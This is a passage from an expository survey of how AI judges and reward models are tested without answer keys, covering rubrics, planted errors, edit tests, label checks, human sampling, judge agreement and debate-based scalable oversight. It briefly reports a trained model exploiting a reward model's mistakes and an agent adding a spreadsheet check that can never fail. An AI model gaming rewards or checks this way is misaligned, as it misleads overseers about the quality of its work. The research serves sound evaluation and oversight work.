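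With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training with the ratings produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, which probably explains much of the advantage. The gains were mostly small, such as from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench. With a weaker judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. Three AI models supplied the labels for measuring accuracy, and one of them also graded the trained models.

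Two reward models with similar scores can even produce opposite results in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out their judgments and did about equally well on three tests, including RewardBench 2 and the preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on separate benchmarks the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse, apparently because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each of their runs, which could hide a late collapse like this.

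Better accuracy sometimes leads to better training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a way of writing more detailed rubrics that made AI judges more accurate on open-ended tasks. These rubrics also gave a stronger reward signal in training than the alternatives. More detailed rubrics can also tell more responses apart, so the stronger signal could come from either that or the improved accuracy.

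Tests based on preference labels also tend to predict selection and training results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences, compares three such tests. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Replacing correctness labels with preference labels therefore does not by itself make a test a reliable guide to usefulness.

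Except for Frick and colleagues' study, these studies measured usefulness mainly with automatic checks, AI judges or other reward models. Motwani and colleagues also used human evaluators in their fiction experiment, but they did not compare many judges' test scores with the results those judges produced. To estimate that relationship well, researchers would need to repeat the 2024 experiment with more reward models. With 30 reward models, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.88. This would require 30 training runs and several times as many votes.

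## Ways to test a judge when there is no answer key

Few developers can train 30 models just to choose a judge, so someone who wants a judge for legal advice or emotional support needs a less demanding test. Researchers have devised several that don't start from an answer key. These tests still need a source of correct verdicts, and each source favours some kinds of task over others.

### Criteria that experts can agree on

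One approach is to have experts answer many small questions about the quality of a response. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), 182 finance and legal professionals wrote 1,100 test questions based on their own work. Each test question has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. For example, a response could lose points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question.

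To choose a judge, the researchers used responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. Two experts and three AI judges each marked whether a response met each criterion. The table gives Cohen's kappa and the macro F1 score, which balances missed criteria against wrongly credited ones:

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
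| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on F1, so the two performed about equally. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.605 means GPT-4.1 and an expert agreed on about 80% of the criteria. This is good evidence that AI judges can apply detailed criteria to professional advice.

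However, the instructions to the experts required each criterion to be true or false, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether a response met it. "The reply names the filing deadline" would qualify, but "The reply strikes the right balance between caution and usefulness" probably would not. Each criterion turns part of an open-ended response into a small checkable task, and qualities that are hard to check this way tend to be left out.

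The experts had also decided beforehand which criteria mattered and how much. Akyürek and colleagues pooled all the criteria to calculate agreement, so a mistake on a vital criterion counts no more than a mistake on a trivial one. Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth 10 points and three worth 2 points each. Response A meets only the first and response B meets only the other three, so A should win by 10 to 6. If a judge wrongly decides that A fails the 10-point criterion, B wins by 6 to 0, even though the judge's other seven verdicts are correct.

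A judge can also apply a poor rubric perfectly, as may have happened in the academic writing experiment by Li and colleagues. Akyürek and colleagues had the criteria reviewed by independent experts, who accepted 93.9% of them. Such a review can catch a wrong criterion but is less likely to reveal a missing one.

HealthBench uses the same approach on a larger scale, with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) reports higher F1 scores than HealthBench, both between judges and experts and between two experts. PRBench's criteria may therefore be easier to apply, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that its judges are better.

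### Errors that the tester plants

Testers can also get correct verdicts by damaging good work, so that they know exactly what is wrong with it. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) did this for MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. The benchmark has 129 criteria, such as keeping fixed numbers out of formulas. Simple rules check 20 of them, and a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109.

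For each of those 109 criteria, the researchers adapted an expert's finished spreadsheet to make one version that clearly met the criterion and one that clearly broke it. The judge graded all 218 versions three times. Experts then graded 12 real attempts by AI agents, and the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with theirs:

| | Planted and clean examples | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
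| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violations that the judge missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Satisfied criteria that it marked as violated | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points between the planted test and the real attempts, but the share of violations that the judge missed more than tripled. The accuracy figures don't show this because violations made up half of the planted test and a much smaller share of the real attempts. The published rates imply about 220 violations among the 1,152 verdicts, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 81% of the time. The judge made about 42 mistakes on the real attempts, compared with the roughly 10 it would have made at the planted test's error rates.

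The planted violations were designed to be unambiguous, but an agent's own mistakes can look like good work. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls in that range, so the check can never fail, but this flaw is harder to spot than a missing check. The 11.1% figure is rough because it comes from only 12 real spreadsheets, but it is still a reason not to rely on planted errors alone.

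Before the test began, Poeltl and colleagues also removed some of the need for judgement. Finance firms differ on conventions such as whether to show costs as negative numbers, so the researchers set house standards and gave them to every agent. The judge could then check each spreadsheet against a known rule instead of deciding whether an alternative was acceptable.

Counting only the errors that a judge catches creates a different problem, because a judge can catch more by complaining more. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, tested judges of class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system and how they relate. Several different diagrams can suit the same description. The researchers made 547 damaged diagrams, each with one planted defect, such as a missing concept or a reversed relationship. They also had people assess whether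 the judges' complaints about ten undamaged diagrams were valid:

| Judge | Planted defects caught | Complaints about undamaged diagrams that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.4% | 31.6% |

Testing a judge on undamaged examples as well as ones with planted defects shows whether it makes false complaints. When Poeltl and colleagues did this with diagrams, GPT-5-mini caught almost as many planted defects as GPT-5.3-Codex, but nearly two-thirds of its complaints about undamaged diagrams were wrong.

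Delcourt and colleagues ran each model with two prompts, which gave six set-ups to compare. The planted defects and the human assessment put 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.62. With six set-ups, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.38 to 0.95, so the study can't establish that planted defects are a good substitute for human assessment. The human assessment was also uncertain, because the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the complaints and another annotator had to settle the rest.

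A judge's score depends partly on which defects the tester plants. The judges caught 98% of the cases in which the researchers added a property from an unrelated subject, but only 62% of those in which they removed a property that belonged. Some planted changes are barely defects at all. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases and found 10 in which the change did little harm. This is a particular risk in open-ended work, where the changed response may be just as good as the original.

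De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues controlled the difficulty in a paper on biomedical judges, also called *Beyond Correctness* like the creative writing paper. They altered the numbers in clinical calculations and added or removed details extracted from reports of medical trials, then scored each altered response against an existing answer key. Their best trained judge chose correctly in 90% of pairs with a large difference in quality and 69% of pairs with a small one. The labels are precise, but the method relies on tasks with answer keys.

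Planting faults works best when someone can describe and insert them. It is easy to put a false date into an essay, but much harder to make the essay slightly less insightful and be sure it worked.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, combine two kinds of small edit in one test. Invariance, S, is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should make no difference. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that should make a difference:

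$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for harmless edits } T$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits } T \text{ that change the right verdict}$$

Here x is the original text, Tx is the edited text and J is the judge's verdict. A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. One that gives every text the same verdict is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity, and the reverse is true of one that changes its verdict after every edit.

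The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" widens the claim, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" strengthens it. Either edit should change the verdict, but reordering the clauses should not.

A language model wrote the edits, and three people independently decided whether each one made the claim go further than the evidence allowed. Seven judges then graded the claims on a scale. The researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that gave it an invariance of at least 0.90, meaning that it ignored at least 90% of harmless edits. At those cut-offs, the judges on average ignored about 19 in 20 harmless edits (invariance 0.945) but missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered (sensitivity 0.319).

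Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. The figures also depend on the cut-offs, because a judge can usually gain sensitivity by losing some invariance. All seven detected wider scope more often than stronger wording. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time, which would be a serious weakness in a judge of research reports.

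Chen and colleagues included a type of edit in the test only if the annotators agreed about it at least 75% of the time. Agreement was lower for padding a sentence with extra words and for adding detail without widening the claim. One annotator often thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two rarely did. The researchers excluded both types of edit, so the invariance figure of 0.945 does not measure the well-known tendency of judges to favour longer text.

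### Labels that a program can predict from style

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels that other researchers use to test judges. They trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, then had the programs predict which response in each pair carried the better label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Label set | Labels predicted from surface features |
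|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-bench human votes | 67.4% |

The paper gives this range of 55% to 67% for five public sets. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses, so it has no figure for pairs.

RewardBench tries to keep the right responses no longer than the wrong ones, so that a judge can't do well just by picking longer responses. Partly as a result, the right response is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, and a program that always picks the shorter one scores 59.7%. The right response is harder to predict from length in RM-Bench because it includes each response in three styles.

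On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, excluding ties. That is less impressive next to the 67% reached by a program that uses response length but can't understand the text than next to the 50% expected from guessing. But length isn't always a misleading clue, since people may prefer a longer answer for its extra information. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the votes reflect that preference or a flaw in the labels.

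A developer can run the same check on any labelled set before using it. If a program that reads only surface features scores 67%, a judge's score of 70% is very little evidence of its ability to judge.

### A small labelled sample from the task itself

The most direct test is to have people label some of the work being judged. A developer could have doctors grade a random sample of 200 replies to medical questions and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. The developer can then use the same grades to correct the judge's average score on thousands of other replies, using a method called prediction-powered inference.

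The correction matters even for a judge that usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by the same amount. Unless we know more about the judge's mistakes, we can safely trust only a lead of more than 20 points.

Dorner and colleagues then work out how much human labelling a judge can save. An estimate based on more labels is more precise, so they express the judge's contribution as a multiplier on the number of labels. With unlimited judge verdicts on unlabelled cases, the best possible multiplier is

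$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the correct ones. If ρ is 0.6, the multiplier is about 1.56, and 200 labels give the same precision as about 310 labels without a judge.

The main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half of the time but no more often than the model it is evaluating. The multiplier therefore cannot exceed 2, so using the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

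For example, if a model gives 900 good responses and 100 bad ones, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are bad responses. If it makes 50 mistakes on good responses and 50 on bad ones, ρ² is about 0.20 and the multiplier is 1.25. If it catches every bad response and wrongly rejects 100 good ones, ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, the highest possible with 100 mistakes.

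Estimating that model's 90% success rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 labels without a judge and at least 480 with this one. The developer would have to repeat the labeling for each new model, because a judge's errors can differ between models, as Fiedler found.

The limit matters most for evaluating new models, which are often better than the available judges. When Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU and MT-bench, the multiplier exceeded 2 only where strong models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. The multiplier can be higher when judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. The proof covers only estimates of a model's average score, so the limit doesn't apply to picking the best of 16 responses.

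If developers stop labelling as soon as the result looks clear, an ordinary confidence interval becomes unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid no matter when labelling stops. Its method also uses the judge's verdicts to choose which cases people should check.

Labelling examples from the target task removes the need to assume that a judge's results on mathematics carry over to medical advice, but it works only where people can supply usable labels. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If doctors disagree about some replies, leaving those replies out would make the sample easier than the real task, while labelling them by majority vote would test only whether the judge can predict the majority.

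Experts tend to cost the most where their opinion matters most. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many human labels a study needs when it also uses an AI judge. The paper suggests that AI ratings may replace human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined, but it keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

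### Agreement among judges

Where people disagree too much to provide a standard, some researchers rely on consistency among judges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, studied emotional support, for which they put the correlation between human raters at only about 0.45. AI judges scored conversations with 49 models on qualities such as knowing when not to give advice. In place of a human standard, Huang and colleagues offer three "certificates" that the scores are trustworthy:

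- Reliability means that judges from different model families rank the models similarly.
- Replication means that a finding holds up with judges other than the main one.
- Historical calibration means that the scores reproduce a known order of capability among models from periods 17 months apart.

The five judge families reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 when the researchers combined them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reliability and replication are not fully independent, because both depend on the same five judges.

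They also describe this agreement as at or above the human level, but combining raters makes people more consistent too. If two raters correlate at r, the usual formula for the reliability of a panel of k raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A panel of five people who correlate at 0.45 would reach about 0.80, close to the judges' 0.84.

High agreement can also come from a shared error. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of a response's true quality, a bias that all the judges share and the judge's own random error, and that these vary independently with variances of 1, 2 and 1. Two judges would then correlate at 3/4 = 0.75, and a panel of five would have a reliability of 0.94. But the panel's correlation with true quality would be only

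$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2+\tfrac{1}{5}}} \approx 0.56$$

Adding judges averages out their random error but does not reduce the bias they share. Shared bias is a realistic concern, since *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* cites earlier findings that different language models often make highly correlated errors.

Historical calibration checks a judge's ranking of models against outside evidence, but that evidence is the models' known order of general capability. Huang and colleagues themselves argue that capability does not carry over evenly to emotional support. On their ten-point scale for restraint in giving advice, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1. If more capable models can be worse at a central part of emotional support, ranking models by capability is weak evidence that a judge recognises good support.

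The researchers made some comparison with human ratings, using support conversations between people. The rank correlation was about 0.40 on one measure and 0.15 on another that handles tied ratings better. Many human ratings were near the top of the scale, so the weak match doesn't prove the judges were wrong. The researchers also tested the scoring on artificial cases with known behaviour, where 13 of 16 predictions held. This test is closer to planting errors than to checking agreement, and it gives firmer evidence about the behaviours they built in.

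Relying on consistency also affects which qualities a test measures. Huang and colleagues had a program propose new qualities to score. The program kept a quality only if adding it raised the product of four terms, which measure how well the qualities tell models apart, how stable their scores are, how well they work on new conversations and how little they duplicate each other. A quality that matters to a grieving person would have little chance of being included if AI judges scored it erratically.

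The researchers also reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85% by rewriting a rubric around things the judges could count. Judges can agree more easily on how many suggestions a reply contains than on whether the person wanted any, but the count is useful only if it reflects what the person needed.

### Questions that even experts cannot answer

Nobody can reliably label some work, such as a research plan that no expert can fully assess. Researchers imitate this situation using questions with known answers. In a "sandwiching" experiment, the model is better at answering the questions than the judge but worse than an expert. The judge answers with the model's help, without consulting the expert, and the researchers then compare the judge's answer with the expert's.

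Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried this with exam questions from MMLU and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. People who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it.

In a debate experiment, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. With the debates, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

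The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had the answers and hid them from the judge. Both experiments therefore use the same exams and reading tests as other work with correctness labels. They can show that help lets a judge reach a right answer it would otherwise miss, but applying that result to questions no expert can answer also assumes that it transfers from questions experts can answer.

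A quotation can settle what happened in a story for a judge who hasn't read it, but it may not help a judge who can't understand a proof. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped AI judges when only the debaters could read the source text. On tasks where judges and debaters had the same access, including mathematics and coding, debate had mixed results compared with having the judge answer directly.
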